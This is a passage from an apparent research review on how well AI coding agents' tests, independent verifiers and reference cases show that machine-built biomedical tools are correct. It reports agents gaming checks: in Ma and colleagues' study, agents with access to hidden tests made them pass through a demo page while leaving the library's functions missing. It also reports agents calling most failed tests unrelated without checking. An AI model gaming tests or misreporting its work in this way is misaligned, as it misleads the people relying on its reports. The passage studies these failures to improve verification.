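A platform needs to know how much more often good work passes its builder's tests than bad work does. The evidence so far doesn't show this, but *FEATUREARC* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from the technology company Tencent, makes it possible to estimate it for general software. The benchmark gave ten coding agents 73 tasks, each to build one software feature in 2 to 10 stages. At each stage the agent receives a written specification, extends its own earlier code and runs whatever tests it likes. Hidden tests then check the new behaviour, but the agent never learns the result.

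The tasks have 263 stages, so ten agents give 2,630 attempts. The agents' own tests were passing at the end of 73.8% of them. Of these, 52.7% passed the hidden tests, compared with 50.4% of all attempts. The published figures allow a reconstruction of the full counts, give or take one or two:

| Agent's last test result | Correct by the hidden tests | Wrong by the hidden tests | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
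| Passed | 1,023 | 918 | 1,941 |
| Failed | 166 | 201 | 367 |
| No test, or no clear result | 137 | 185 | 322 |
| All attempts | 1,326 | 1,304 | 2,630 |

A platform that admitted whatever passed its builder's tests would have admitted 1,023 of 1,326 correct attempts, or 77%, and 918 of 1,304 wrong ones, or 70%. In the version of Bayes' rule given earlier, what matters is the ratio of these two rates:

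0.77 ÷ 0.70 ≈ 1.1

A pass thus raises the odds that the work is right by about 10%, from 1.02 to 1.11. This is slightly better than the bare execution check on MoSciBench, where a pass left the odds unchanged.

Stages that passed the agent's own tests were only one or two percentage points more likely to be correct than stages overall, whether the previous stage was correct or wrong. After a correct stage, 70.2% of all next stages were correct, compared with 71.3% of those that passed the agent's tests. After a wrong stage, the figures were 22.6% and 24.5%. This setting may be unusually hard, because in later stages agents build on their own earlier mistakes, whereas many scientific tools are short and written in one go. That difficulty explains why so many attempts failed, but not why the tests were uninformative.

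The agents differed in how well their own tests predicted whether their work was right. Claude Opus 5.5, the best performer, was right in 68.6% of the stages where its tests passed and 68.1% of those where they failed. Kimi K3 was right slightly more often when its tests failed than when they passed. The other eight agents were right more often when their tests passed, by at least 8 percentage points, though two of those gaps are based on fewer than 20 failures.

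Failing tests carried so little information partly because they often failed for reasons unrelated to the task. In 321 of the 367 stages that ended with a failure, the agent said the failure was unrelated or already existed. It had checked this in only 23 cases, by running the same test on the code from before the stage.

Passing tests were little evidence that the code was correct, for the same reasons as in the finite-element study. Wang and colleagues identified 239 stages where the agent started from sound code, its tests touched every requirement and passed, and the result was still wrong. The cause was faulty logic or a misread specification in 54.4% of them, and a missed case or partial implementation in 24.3%. The hidden tests seem to have been fair. In a sample of 60 such stages, the first expectation the code failed to meet was always either written in a specification or implied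 by the specifications or the existing code.

Other evidence is less bleak. *Done, But Still Working* (2026) followed 893 bug-fixing runs by Qwen3.6-27B up to the first time it passed a test it had chosen to run. When the agent had run the test file that matters for the bug, its fix was correct 72% of the time. When it had run only other tests from the project, or only a script of its own, the figure was 60%. The tests that other people wrote for an existing project therefore seem to help, but a brand-new biomedical tool has none. Among runs of one agent that passed a self-test, 25% to 34% did so with a wrong fix, and only 2% to 6% reached a correct one with further work.

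Stricter tests can make a pass stronger evidence that a tool is correct, but they can also reject more correct tools. *SWEPatchTest* (2026) ran test suites written by agents on thousands of correct and incorrect bug fixes. The set-up that was best at rejecting incorrect fixes rejected 88.57% of them, but accepted only 50.20% of the correct ones. Taken at face value, those rates mean a correct fix was about 4.4 times as likely to pass as an incorrect one, four times the ratio for the FeatureArc agents' own tests. A platform that can tolerate sending back half its good tools might accept that trade-off, provided the builder cannot revise its tool against the same suite.

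### Checking a tool on the question it came from

Some systems do not ask the builder for expected answers, because they make each tool from a question that already has one. *ToolLibGen* (2025) describes a large-scale system of this kind from Salesforce AI Research. The system gives GPT-5 a question with a worked answer, and GPT-5 turns the reasoning into one or more Python functions. A second model, GPT-4.1, then tries to answer the same question with the new tool. If GPT-4.1 uses the tool properly and gets the right answer, the tool passes. Otherwise GPT-5 revises the tool, for at most three rounds. The system later merges related tools and checks the merged versions on the same source questions.

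One of its libraries is medical. It began with 100,000 questions, from which the system made 142,000 tools and merged them into 5,800.

This check has a real advantage over the ordinary loop, since the expected answer does not come from the code. It is still weaker than it looks, for several reasons:

- The builder has seen the question and its answer, so a tool that works only for that question passes.
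- GPT-4.1 could answer most of the medical questions without any tool, so a right answer is poor evidence that the tool is right. The instruction to use the tool helps only in part.
- The medical answers were themselves uncertain. The researchers had GPT-5 answer each question again and kept those where it agreed with the original, so the model that wrote the tools also helped to choose the answer key.
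- The text makes a pass the condition for entry, but the printed algorithm adds the tool when the rounds run out, whether or not it ever passed. The last revision would then enter with no test at all.

With the medical library, GPT-4.1's accuracy rose by 8.9 percentage points on questions from the set used to make the tools, and by 3.3 points on medical questions from elsewhere. With the original, unmerged tools, its accuracy on the outside questions fell from 55.8% to 54.6%, although two smaller models improved. The fall may be due more to the difficulty of finding the right tool among 142,000 than to faulty code. Either way, a tool's success on its source question did not guarantee that it would help with other questions.

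Ma and colleagues found a starker version of the same problem when they let agents run the 222 hidden tests during development. The agents could see which tests passed but not how they worked. The agents used the tests in 11 runs, and all 11 scored 221 or 222. But in 7 of those runs, the agent had built at least one of the table's four main functions into a demonstration page and left the library's own version unused or missing. The page passed the tests, but another programmer who installed the library would not have got all the functionality that had been tested, which is the most important failure for a shared library.

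### What Test-Time Tool Evolution verifies

*Beyond Static Tools* (Lu, Kong and colleagues, 2026) presents Test-Time Tool Evolution, a system that adds tools to its library while it answers scientific questions. It splits a question into steps, looks for a stored tool for each, and writes a new one if no stored tool matches closely enough. A new tool can enter the library only if its syntax is valid, it runs, and it passes "domain validation", which Lu and colleagues describe only in general terms. The system then breaks the tool into small functions and stores those that do not closely resemble a function it already has.

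The published prompt instructs the model to write each function with one small test example and then "simulate" running it. In simulating a run, the model may well predict the intended output rather than the one the code would produce. Lu and colleagues also mention a sandbox for running code, so the code is probably executed as well. Neither simulation nor execution supplies a test oracle from outside the model.

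The filter against duplicates could also protect a faulty tool. Suppose the library already holds the upside-down log fold change function and the system later writes a correct one. The two would look almost identical, so the filter would probably discard the correct one. The published algorithm would then count this as another use of the old function, making the system less likely to remove it when space runs out.

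For their benchmark library of 925 tools in physics, chemistry, mathematics and materials science, Lu and colleagues set a higher bar and kept only functions that had helped to produce a known correct answer. That is a sound idea as long as the known answer is correct, and one of their own worked examples shows how it can go wrong. The question asks how much silver a current of 8.46 amperes deposits on a tray in 8 hours. Each silver ion takes up one electron, so Faraday's law gives:

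8.46 A × 28,800 s ÷ 96,485 C/mol × 107.87 g/mol ≈ 272 g

Lu and colleagues list 33.98 g as the correct answer, but that is about what one hour of current would deposit. They therefore count 285.6 g, which is 5% above the true value of about 272 g, as a failure and 31.6 g as a success. A library that relied on this false oracle would have kept the wrong tool.

### What self-written tests are still good for

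A platform should still ask the building agent for tests. They catch crashes before a reviewer spends time on a tool that doesn't run, and a builder that has to supply a working example must at least have loaded its tool and called it once. The tests are also useful documentation, because a real input and output can show a caller what the description leaves out, such as the layout of the table or which group is the baseline. A biologist who reads "treated 200, untreated 100, result −1" has a fair chance of noticing that the sign is wrong, even though the test passes.

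These tests may be most useful for detecting later changes. Scientific tools depend on other software, and an update to a statistics package can alter a result without any error message. A stored test reveals the change when the platform reruns it. It needs no independent source for the right answer, because it only compares new output with earlier output. However, the test must give the same result every time, and generated tests may not. *Beyond Code Generation* cites a trial at Instagram in which 75% of a language model's test cases built correctly, but only 57% passed reliably.

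A test whose expected answers come from the tool's own output preserves errors as well as correct results. If someone later corrects an inverted fraction in the tool, the old test will fail, and an agent told to make all the tests pass may restore the error. A platform can reduce this risk by labelling these tests as records of the tool's past output and keeping them separate from tests whose expected answers come from an outside source.

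## Tests written by a separate verifier

A verifier that did not build the tool can write tests before seeing any of its output, so it cannot copy that output into the expected answers. It also has to interpret the request itself and may think of cases the builder missed. How much this helps depends on what the builder and verifier have in common. The measurements below come from web services, general software and engineering calculations, and none covers biomedical tools made by agents.

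### What independence can mean

The easiest way to make a verifier more independent is to start it in a new conversation, where it never sees the builder's reasoning. This alone may not help much. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) had models look for 150 planted errors in 30 pieces of code and writing, a task that tests reviewing rather than test writing. The model that had produced the material scored 27.1% when it reviewed its work in the original conversation and 28.6% in a new one, on a scale that combines errors found with false alarms. This 1.5-point difference could easily be due to chance.

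A platform can also hide the code from the verifier. In *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026) put faults into 145 past code changes to Qiskit and two standard libraries for scientific data analysis, SciPy and pandas. They then had Claude Haiku 4.5 write tests with the faulty code in view. Depending on the project, 8% to 17% of the tests required the faulty behaviour and would fail once somebody fixed it, while only 2.4% to 4.8% exposed the fault. In one SciPy case, the fault inverted a check for a missing setting, which made an ordinary call crash, and the generated test required the crash.

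The set-up encouraged this, because the model had up to six rounds to make each test pass on the faulty code. But Charoosaei and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which tests detected 25% of faults, and only about 14% when a model had generated the tests from faulty code.

Using a different model might help if it misses different errors. In Song's experiment, one review by the original model plus one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7% of the planted errors, against 42.7% for two reviews by the original model. However, the mixed pair did not find significantly more errors than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so GPT-5.4 may simply have been the better reviewer. Models from different companies also make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found substantial overlap in models' wrong answers to multiple-choice questions, with more overlap between more accurate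 models.

The verifier's success should not depend on approving the tool. Sion and April (2026), in *Who Verifies the Builder?*, argue that the builder's loop should not start, configure or stop the verifier, and that the verifier should not repair what it tests. SkillFoundry breaks the second rule because the model that tests a skill also repairs it until it passes. These rules seem sound, but none of the experiments here measures how much they matter.

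### Specification first, then code

Sion and April combine these ideas in a procedure with two phases of testing:

1. Before any code exists, a person approves a "Verification Contract", which lists what the builder's program must be shown to do.
2. In Phase A, a verifier in a fresh context reads the specification, the contract and the program's public interface, but not its code. It writes tests and notes anything ambiguous. These tests are then frozen.
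3. In Phase B, the verifier can read the code but not change it. It adds tests aimed at weak points it can now see, and leaves the Phase A tests alone.
4. When a test fails, the builder receives a counterexample: the input, what the program did and the requirement it violated. The builder never receives the test itself or a suggested fix. It can repair the program or object that the specification doesn't require what the test demands.
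5. A person reads a report on each requirement, including what nobody verified, and decides.

For the log fold change tool with the upside-down fraction, the counterexample might be "treated 200, untreated 100, returned −1, but the specification requires a positive value when treatment raises activity". The builder can fix the tool from this without learning which other inputs the verifier tried, and so cannot tune the tool to the tests the way the Copilot agents did when they could run the 222 hidden tests.

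### How to test a test

To find out whether a set of tests would notice a mistake, someone has to supply mistakes. A seeded fault is an error put into a program for this purpose. Mutation testing automates the idea: software makes many copies of the program, each with one small change, and runs the tests on every copy. Each changed copy is a mutant, and a test kills a mutant by failing on it. Take a correct three-line version of the tool:

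```
def log_fold_change(treated, untreated):
    ratio = treated / untreated
    return log2(ratio)
```

One mutant swaps the two names in the second line, which turns the fraction upside down. Another replaces the division with a multiplication. Three possible tests fare as follows:

| Test | Correct tool returns | Swapped names | Multiplication |
|---|---|---|---|
| treated 5, untreated 5, expect 0 | 0 | 0, survives | 4.64, killed |
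| treated 2, untreated 1, expect 1 | 1 | −1, killed | 1, survives |
| treated 4, untreated 2, expect 1 | 1 | −1, killed | 3, killed |

All three tests run every line of the function, so a coverage report would show the same line coverage for each. The mutation score is the share of mutants that the tests kill. Testers try to exclude from the count any mutants that behave exactly like the original on every input, because no test could kill them.

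A high mutation score shows that the tests are sensitive to changes in the code, but not that their expected answers are right. If the original function had the fraction upside down and the third test expected −1, that test would still kill both mutants, and the faulty tool would pass.

### The study with 46 seeded faults

Sion and April tried their procedure on three small web services, one for documents and payments, one for room bookings, and one for equipment loans. They registered their two main hypotheses before the experiment. Each service had ten written requirements, and the three services had 46 seeded faults in total. Claude Sonnet 5.5 built each service five times, which gave 15 programs. The verifier was either Sonnet 5.5 in a fresh context or GPT-5.5, a model from another company. Sion and April left the contract and the final report out of the experiment and gave the verifiers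 the specification directly.

| Who wrote the tests | Seeded faults detected | False oracles | Correct programs blocked | Blocked after a repair to the test software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Builder | 85.1% | 0.6% | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Same model, Phase A only | 90.6% | 1.9% | 13 of 15 | 6 of 15 |
| Same model, Phase B only | 93.7% | 1.0% | 11 of 15 | 6 of 15 |
| Same model, both phases | 95.4% | 0.7% | 14 of 15 | 8 of 15 |
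| GPT-5.5, both phases | 85.1% | 2.3% | 4 of 15 | 0 of 15 |

Five runs on 46 faults gave 230 chances to detect a fault. The builder's tests missed 34 of these chances, and the two-phase verifier using the same model missed 10. The improvement is real but comes from a few faults. The verifier did better on 11 of the 46, the builder did better on one, and they tied on the other 34 faults. On the equipment-loan service, they detected exactly the same faults.

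Where the verifier did better, the builder had usually implemented a subtle point correctly but not tested it. For example, the payment service uses a key to avoid charging a customer twice when a request is repeated. The builder correctly tied the key to the user, but a seeded fault tied it to the login session instead. The builder's tests caught this fault and a similar one in none of 10 chances, while the verifier's tests caught them in 6.

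When the verifier used both phases, Phase A contributed more than Phase B: 27 detections came from Phase A alone, 7 from Phase B alone, and 186 from both. When each phase ran by itself, Phase B did slightly better than Phase A, so seeing the code did no visible harm. But this code was correct, unlike the code in Charoosaei and colleagues' experiment, so it had no errors for the verifier to copy.

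GPT-5.5, the verifier from another company, did no better than the builder's own tests. It detected 13 faults less often than the same-model verifier, and none more often. This is weak evidence against using a different provider, because only one pair of models was compared and a difference in ability could also explain the result. GPT-5.5 also used about half as many tokens, so it may have done less work.

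The larger limitation for a platform is that all 15 programs were correct, so the study could not measure how often a verifier would keep a wrong tool out. It used seeded faults as a substitute, which probably make the builder's tests look better than they are. Any error left in a finished program is one the builder's tests missed, whereas a seeded fault is added afterwards, so those tests may still catch it. This may partly explain why the builder's tests caught 85% of the faults here, while agents' own tests let through 70% of the wrong work in FeatureArc. No builder misread the specification either, so the study did not cover the kind of error a second reader should be best placed to catch.

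### Correct programs that the tests blocked

All 15 programs that passed their builders' tests were correct, so a platform that relied on those tests would have admitted no incorrect programs. Requiring programs to pass every test from the two-phase verifier would have meant rejecting 14 correct ones.

Six of those 14 rejections came from a defect in the test harness, the software that runs the tests. The harness called every test without inputs, so tests written to run on a list of inputs crashed regardless of what the program did. This accounted for 282 of the 323 verifier tests that failed on the reference program, a version known to be correct. In one booking run, the builder identified the defect, reported it, and left its code unchanged. After the harness was repaired, the two-phase tests still blocked 8 of the 15.

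The rest of the 323 were false oracles, tests that reject correct behaviour because the expected answer is wrong or the specification never required it. They made up only 0.7% to 2.3% of the verifiers' tests. A small share can still do a lot of damage when a tool has to pass every test. If a fraction f of tests are false oracles, and they occur independently, then for n tests:

chance of at least one false oracle = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

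With f at 0.7% and 100 tests, this is about 50%. The formula is a rough guide because a false oracle doesn't always block a correct program. GPT-5.5 wrote the largest share of the false oracles, yet its tests blocked no correct programs after the repair. Most false oracles checked for something the specification left open, and a builder can sometimes satisfy such a check without breaking any requirement.

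When Sion and April counted only tests that the reference program passed, the number of blocked programs fell to 2. Both had failed tests that required the service to accept passwords made of characters that cannot be encoded, which the reference program happened to do. A platform cannot filter tests this way for a new tool because it has no program it knows is correct, but somebody can look into the builder's objections.

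In *Meta-Engineering Harnesses for AI-Native Software Production*, Sengupta, Briggs and Myshakivskyi (2026) describe how their company, HireNimbus, handles failed tests. Before anyone changes the code, an "arbiter" classifies each failure as a bug, a gap in the specification, noise from the test environment, or an ambiguity that allows several correct answers. Only bugs go back to the builder for repair. The crashes in Sion and April's harness would have counted as noise, and the password tests as an ambiguity. People still handle the failures that the arbiter can't classify reliably.

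The verifiers found ambiguities early, raising at least one open question in 91% of the Phase A runs. For a tool that "compares gene activity between two conditions", the obvious question is which condition is the baseline. Such questions are much easier to settle before the tool is admitted than after.

### Why another study found much worse tests

In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) had four models write test suites from specifications of changes to open-source Python projects. They ran the suites on the human developers' correct code and on incorrect versions that models had written.

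| Model that wrote the suite | Suites that accepted the correct human code | Suites that rejected wrong code | Projects with wrong code to test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 55.9% | 13.0% | 7 |
| GLM-5.2 | 42.2% | 83.5% | 20 |
| Kimi K3 | 35.5% | 68.5% | 8 |
| GPT-5.6 | 30.1% | 50.8% | 10 |

Sion and April's false-oracle rate of about 1% is per test, while Cuadron and Gupta's acceptance rate of 30% to 56% is per suite, and a single bad test is enough to make a suite reject a correct program. Counted by suite, Sion and April's two-phase tests accepted 7 of 15 correct programs after the harness repair, or 47%, and the Phase A tests accepted 9, or 60%, so the two studies are much closer than they first appear. Some gap probably remains, because Sion and April's builder had up to three rounds to respond to the tests, while the human code in Cuadron and Gupta's study did not change.

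The specifications also differed. Sion and April revised one of theirs after a pilot to state four subtle interactions precisely. In Cuadron and Gupta's study, language models wrote the specifications from the developers' hidden tests and were told to add nothing that those tests did not cover. Three models then had to agree that each specification was sufficient for passing the hidden tests. Someone who writes new tests from such a specification will soon reach behaviour that it doesn't mention, and will have to guess what the developers chose.

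*LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026), a literature review, warns that an expected answer based only on a model's own knowledge can be wrong without any sign of the error. Many tools in shared libraries are described in only a sentence or two, which leaves the verifier even more to guess. Weaker models are also worse at working out expected answers. In *Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation* (2026), two small models proposed outputs that matched those of accepted programs in only 28% to 59% of cases.

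The faults also came from different sources. Sion and April made deliberate single edits, while Cuadron and Gupta used mistakes that models had really made. Cuadron and Gupta tested each model's suites on projects where that same model had made mistakes. Fable's suites rejected only 13% of the wrong code, which might be because Fable misread the specification the same way when writing the code and the tests. But this figure comes from seven projects and has a 95% interval of 1% to 29%, so it is too uncertain to confirm that explanation.

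Models did little better when they could read the code. Cuadron and Gupta had ten models judge finished implementations, half of which were wrong, and let the models write and run tests. Claude Opus 5.5 was best at telling correct implementations from wrong ones, but it accepted 77% of the wrong ones along with 92% of the correct ones. A correct implementation was about 1.2 times as likely to pass as a wrong one, only slightly above the ratio of 1.1 for agents' own tests in FeatureArc.

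The three GPT models accepted 68% to 82% of their own wrong implementations, compared with 37% to 52% of other models'. They also rejected far fewer of their own correct implementations, so they seem to have been more lenient towards their own work in general. A different model would therefore have been a stricter verifier, but not necessarily better at telling correct implementations from wrong ones.

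A verifier cannot test for a requirement that nobody wrote down. At HireNimbus, one agent built a payment feature and another wrote tests from the same specification without seeing the code. The program passed the tests but later charged customers the wrong final amount, because it ignored deposits paid outside the card system and did not apply discounts correctly. Sengupta and colleagues found that the specification had mentioned neither case. Similarly, if a specification doesn't say whether cells or patients are the independent observations, both builder and verifier could count cells.

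### A coder and a tester on scientific code

The finite-element study provides the evidence closest to biomedical tools. Hamdi and colleagues tried a separate tester after seeing how narrowly agents tested their own programs. They paired Claude Fable 5.1 with GPT-6 Astra, one as coder and the other as tester, and then swapped the roles. The tester received the specification and a compiled program that it could run but not read. It kept its tests from one version to the next, sent the coder written comments and the names of failed tests, and alone decided when to submit.

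Unlike in Sion and April's procedure, the tester could suggest corrections and rewrite or delete its own earlier tests.

In one attempt, Astra's tests exposed errors that Fable's own check had missed. Fable wrote a program for materials that stretch a great deal, such as rubber, and its results matched a known exact solution to about 11 decimal places. Astra then tried other loads and meshes, and 7 of its 15 tests failed. Fable corrected one calculation, which left 4 failures. Astra next moved the whole boundary by the same amount, which should move all the material by that amount, and found that an interior point moved to the wrong place. Fable traced this to a wrong derivative. The third version passed all 27 of the tests Astra had by then, as well as the researchers' own checks.

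The estimated chance that three attempts at a task would all be correct was 88.8% with Astra as coder and Fable as tester, and 84.7% with the roles reversed. No single agent exceeded 78.8%.

These figures overstate the benefit of separation. The single agents ran on six other models, and nobody ran Fable or Astra alone as an agent. When limited to one answer and unable to run code, Fable had already scored 79.4% and Astra 68.8%. Some of the gain must come from using two strong models, and some probably comes from letting them run and revise code, which also helped most of the other models. A fair test would give Fable alone the same budget as the pair.

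The testers eventually approved a program in each of the 170 attempts, and 16 of those programs (9.4%) were wrong. For a platform, this is the more useful figure. Fifteen of the 16 came from the two tasks in which the coder itself had to work out the shape functions of a particular triangular element. In the earlier test-writing exercise, all of Fable's and Astra's tests for those shape functions had been good, but when they tested each other's code, they approved a wrong program in 8 of 10 attempts at the same task.

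## Checks against known reference results

A verifier that works out its own expected answers can miss the builder's mistake, as Fable and Astra did with the triangular element. The researchers found those errors because they already had results to compare the programs with. A biomedical platform can make the same kind of comparison with reference cases, which are inputs whose correct output is known from an outside source.

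### Building a reference case

A reference case needs a fixed input, fixed software versions, an expected output from a source other than the tool's builder, and a tolerance (the largest difference from the expected output that still passes). The airway muscle data that Gao and colleagues analysed can provide such a case for the log fold change tool.

| Part | In the airway case |
|---|---|
| Input | Counts for 63,677 genes in 8 samples, with a request to compare treated with untreated cells while controlling for donor |
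| Software | The language R, its statistics package DESeq2 and everything they depend on, each at a recorded version |
| Expected output | Log₂ fold change of +2.63 for *CRISPLD2* and +2.95 for *DUSP1*; 2,211 genes up and 1,817 down |
| Tolerance | ±0.005 for the fold changes, which is the rounding in the published values; a few genes either way for the counts |

A correct tool returns +2.63 for *CRISPLD2*, which means the gene became about six times as active under treatment. The tool with the upside-down fraction returns −2.63, which is off by 5.26, roughly a thousand times the tolerance. But the faulty tool gets the total number of changed genes right, along with the adjusted p-value for *CRISPLD2*, 4.4 × 10⁻⁴⁶, so it would have passed if the platform had stored only those two results.

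This kind of reversal can easily happen in real code. By default, R sorts group names alphabetically and takes the first as the baseline. If the groups are named "treated" and "untreated", a builder who forgets to set the baseline gets the change in untreated cells relative to treated cells.

The +2.63 for *CRISPLD2* comes from ToolUniverse's own run, so it is an independent reference for testing other groups' candidate tools, but testing ToolUniverse's own tools against it only compares them with past output. A statistician could make the value more trustworthy by running DESeq2 directly on the same table. Anyone can check the sign by looking at the gene's eight raw counts.

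Fixing the software versions can be the hardest part of the check. *ToolRosella* (Di, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that turns scientific code repositories into tools. The system failed on 81 of 122 repositories at the first attempt, and missing or incompatible software caused 61 of those failures. After three rounds of repair, it had converted 61.5% of the repositories, compared with 90.2% for human engineers with an AI assistant. A conversion counted as a success if an agent could call at least three of the resulting tools and get valid outputs, which is a weaker test than matching a known result.

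The platform also needs to record how each comparison was made. *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers* (2026) describes a workspace that offers a good model. A file lists the source paper, a hash (a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes), the computing environment, instructions for rerunning the work, and whether the agent could see the original code. Failed runs stay in the record, so a reviewer can see whether a tool matched on the first attempt or the tenth.

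### How close is close enough

Some outputs should match the reference exactly. The standard sequence of the human protein p53, for example, has 393 amino acids, and a ToolUniverse tool that gets one of them wrong has returned a different protein. Gene names, database identifiers and group labels should also match exactly.

Calculated decimals rarely match to the last digit, because computers round at every step and a different order of addition gives slightly different rounding. A common rule for these values combines two allowances:

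|result − reference| ≤ a + r × |reference|

Here a is a fixed allowance and r is a proportion of the reference value. The fixed allowance is needed when the reference is near zero, because a proportion of it is then almost nothing. But a fixed allowance can make the test useless for very small numbers. If a were 0.001 for the *CRISPLD2* p-value, a tool that returned 0.0005 would pass, although its answer is more than 10⁴² times too large. It is better to compare the logarithms of such values.

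A loose tolerance lets errors through. A tool that used natural logarithms instead of base 2 would return 1.82 for *CRISPLD2*, and a tolerance of ±1 would accept it. The engineering test by GPT-5.6 Luna had the same fault and would have passed an answer of zero. A tolerance can also be too tight. A test that accepts only 2.63 rejects a correct tool that returns 2.6314. Worse, it gives the builder a reason to round or adjust the output until it fits.

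The right tolerance also depends on how the tool is described. Two respected statistical packages can give somewhat different fold changes for the same gene. A tool described as running DESeq2 should match DESeq2's results closely. If a tool is described only as estimating the change, the tolerance should cover the differences between accepted methods.

In electronics, *DS2Agent* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sets out a strict policy for agents that model devices from their datasheets. The system fixes the expected values before it builds the model, and a separate verifier reuses them after every repair. Values read from the device's registers must match exactly unless the datasheet allows several. Decimal values may differ only by an amount that the datasheet supports. Biomedical papers seldom state a tolerance so clearly, so someone usually has to choose one, and should do so before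 seeing the candidate tool's output.

Many biomedical methods use random numbers, for instance to choose starting points when they group similar cells. Fixing the seed, the number that starts the random sequence, makes a program repeatable, but a correct program written another way will still give a different answer. The platform can instead run the reference method and the candidate many times with different seeds and compare their average results.

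Suppose the reference method's score has a standard deviation of 0.02 from run to run, and each program runs 20 times. If the candidate is equally variable, the standard error of the difference between the averages is 0.02 × √(1/20 + 1/20), or about 0.006. If the test allows differences of up to two standard errors, a correct tool would fail about 5% of the time on any one output, and about 64% of the time on at least one of 20 independent outputs. Raising the limit to three standard errors cuts the 64% to about 5%, but lets larger errors through, so the platform may need more runs.

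### Tools extracted from a paper's tutorials

Published software often comes with tutorials that show both the input and the result, and Miao, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive and Reliable AI Agents*, use them as reference cases. Their system, Paper2Agent, turns a paper and its code into a set of tools that agents can call through MCP:

1. It downloads the code and sets up a clean environment with fixed software versions.
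2. It finds the tutorials and runs them from start to finish, recording their inputs, outputs and figures.
3. It rewrites each reusable step as a function, with the tutorial's fixed values turned into inputs that a caller can change.
4. A testing agent runs the functions on the tutorials' own examples and repairs them until they match the recorded results. It leaves out any function that keeps failing.
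5. The system locks the functions that pass, so that later agents call the same code instead of writing their own version, and links each function to the original source.

Miao and colleagues tried this on AlphaGenome, a Google DeepMind model that predicts how a change in DNA affects gene activity and other processes. Paper2Agent made 22 tools in about three hours without human help. The researchers then wrote 15 questions based on the tutorial and 15 with new variants, tissues or cell types, and ran AlphaGenome's code themselves to get the correct answers. All three agents in the comparison used Claude Sonnet 4.

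| Agent | Tutorial questions correct | New questions correct |
|---|---|---|
| Agent with the Paper2Agent tools | 15 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| Claude Code with AlphaGenome's code | 9 of 15 | 12 of 15 |
| Biomni | 6 of 15 | 9 of 15 |

This is good evidence that locked, tested tools are more reliable than code an agent writes for each question, but weaker evidence that the tools will work on unfamiliar inputs. The other two agents did better on the new questions than on the tutorial ones, so the new questions were probably easier, and the answers to the published examples are the same kinds of value as in the tutorial. Matching AlphaGenome's output also doesn't show that AlphaGenome's predictions are right.

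Paper2Agent made seven tools from Scanpy, a package for analysing single cells, and an agent used them to process three public datasets that did not come with the package. Miao and colleagues report that the results matched those of human researchers but don't give a numerical tolerance.

Tests on tutorial examples can miss errors, as the published code for one AlphaGenome tool shows. The code gives every part of the DNA variant a default value (chromosome 22, position 36201698, a change from A to C). If an agent forgot to supply the position, the tool would presumably still return a plot, but for the wrong place in the genome. These defaults look like the tutorial's example, and a test on that example would pass whether or not the caller's input reached the model.

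Locking the code of the AlphaGenome tools does not prevent changes to the model they query, which runs on Google's servers. The platform has to rerun the reference cases to detect such changes.

### Right numbers, disputed gene

Miao and colleagues also asked the AlphaGenome agent to explain why a DNA variant on chromosome 1 is associated with LDL cholesterol levels. Studies that link variants to traits often can't identify which nearby gene is responsible. The original AlphaGenome paper emphasised *CELSR2* and *PSRC1*, but the agent favoured *SORT1*.

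| Gene | AlphaGenome score in liver | p-value in measured liver data |
|---|---|---|
| *SORT1* | 0.99982 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶⁵ |
| *CELSR2* | 0.99998 | 4.7 × 10⁻⁴⁶ |
| *PSRC1* | 0.99998 | 8.5 × 10⁻⁵⁰ |

The score measures how extreme the variant's predicted effect on a gene is compared with other variants' effects. When the researchers checked the agent's answer, they took the p-values from GTEx, a public collection of data on gene activity in human tissues.

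All three scores are close to the maximum, and *SORT1* has the lowest, so the scores alone could not have led the agent to choose it. The agent's other reason was that *SORT1* encodes a protein involved in releasing LDL and a related particle. That is a sensible biological argument, and the agent may well be right, but it did not come from the tool. A reference case that checks the scores would pass whichever gene the agent chose.

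A platform that used the original paper's conclusion as the expected answer might reject a tool that computes every score correctly because the agent using it interpreted the scores differently. Reference cases should therefore contain the tool's outputs, and someone should review the scientific conclusion separately.

Miao and colleagues present the disagreement as a strength because it lets researchers re-examine published conclusions with little effort. They also acknowledge that it is hard to identify the causal gene when one variant affects several neighbouring genes. In another trial, their system picked one of 209 candidate variants as a likely cause of increased ADHD risk, but there is no reference answer to check that choice against. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), a survey of the field, treats reproducing a paper's results and avoiding unsupported extrapolation as separate requirements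 for such agents, since an agent can reproduce the results and still draw conclusions they don't support.

### Tests withheld from the builder

Paper2Agent's builder can read the tutorials that contain the expected answers. *LLM Agents Making Agent Tools* (Wölflein, Ferber and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem with a benchmark called TM-Bench. Each of its 15 tasks, most of them medical, requires an agent to turn a code repository into a tool. The agent gets a one-sentence description, the repository and one example input, but no expected output. The researchers then test each tool on two or three other inputs, using 42 inputs and 124 unit tests across all tasks. The tests check whether the tool runs without crashing, whether its output has the right type, size and values, and whether it produces any required files. A tool counts as correct only if it passes all its tests.

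They compared their own system, ToolMaker, with OpenHands, a general coding agent. Both used GPT-4o.

| | ToolMaker | OpenHands |
|---|---|---|
| Correct tools | 12 of 15 | 3 of 15 |
| Inputs handled correctly | 37 of 42 | 9 of 42 |
| Unit tests passed | 116 of 124 | 31 of 124 |

Seven of the OpenHands tools never ran because installation crashed. ToolMaker did worse on the benchmark's core biomedical tasks than on the rest. It got 7 of 10 tasks right in pathology, radiology and molecular biology, and all 5 of the others.

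ToolMaker runs each tool on the example input, uses GPT-4o to check whether the result is plausible, and revises the tool until it passes. If ToolMaker followed this procedure every time, three wrong tools passed the plausibility check, and only the withheld tests showed that they were wrong.

The share of unit tests passed can make a tool look much better than it is. For a task that checks a cancer biomarker, both systems' tools passed 4 of 6 unit tests but failed on both inputs. A platform should therefore require each case to pass as a whole.

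ToolMaker's protein tool failed on one of three inputs because that sequence contained a masked position, a placeholder for an unknown amino acid, and the example given to ToolMaker had none. When the researchers added a mask to the example and ran ToolMaker again, the new tool passed every test. ToolMaker could evidently build a tool that handled masks, but the original example hadn't shown that this was required. A platform that revises an example in this way should find a new withheld case, because the old one has become part of the instructions.

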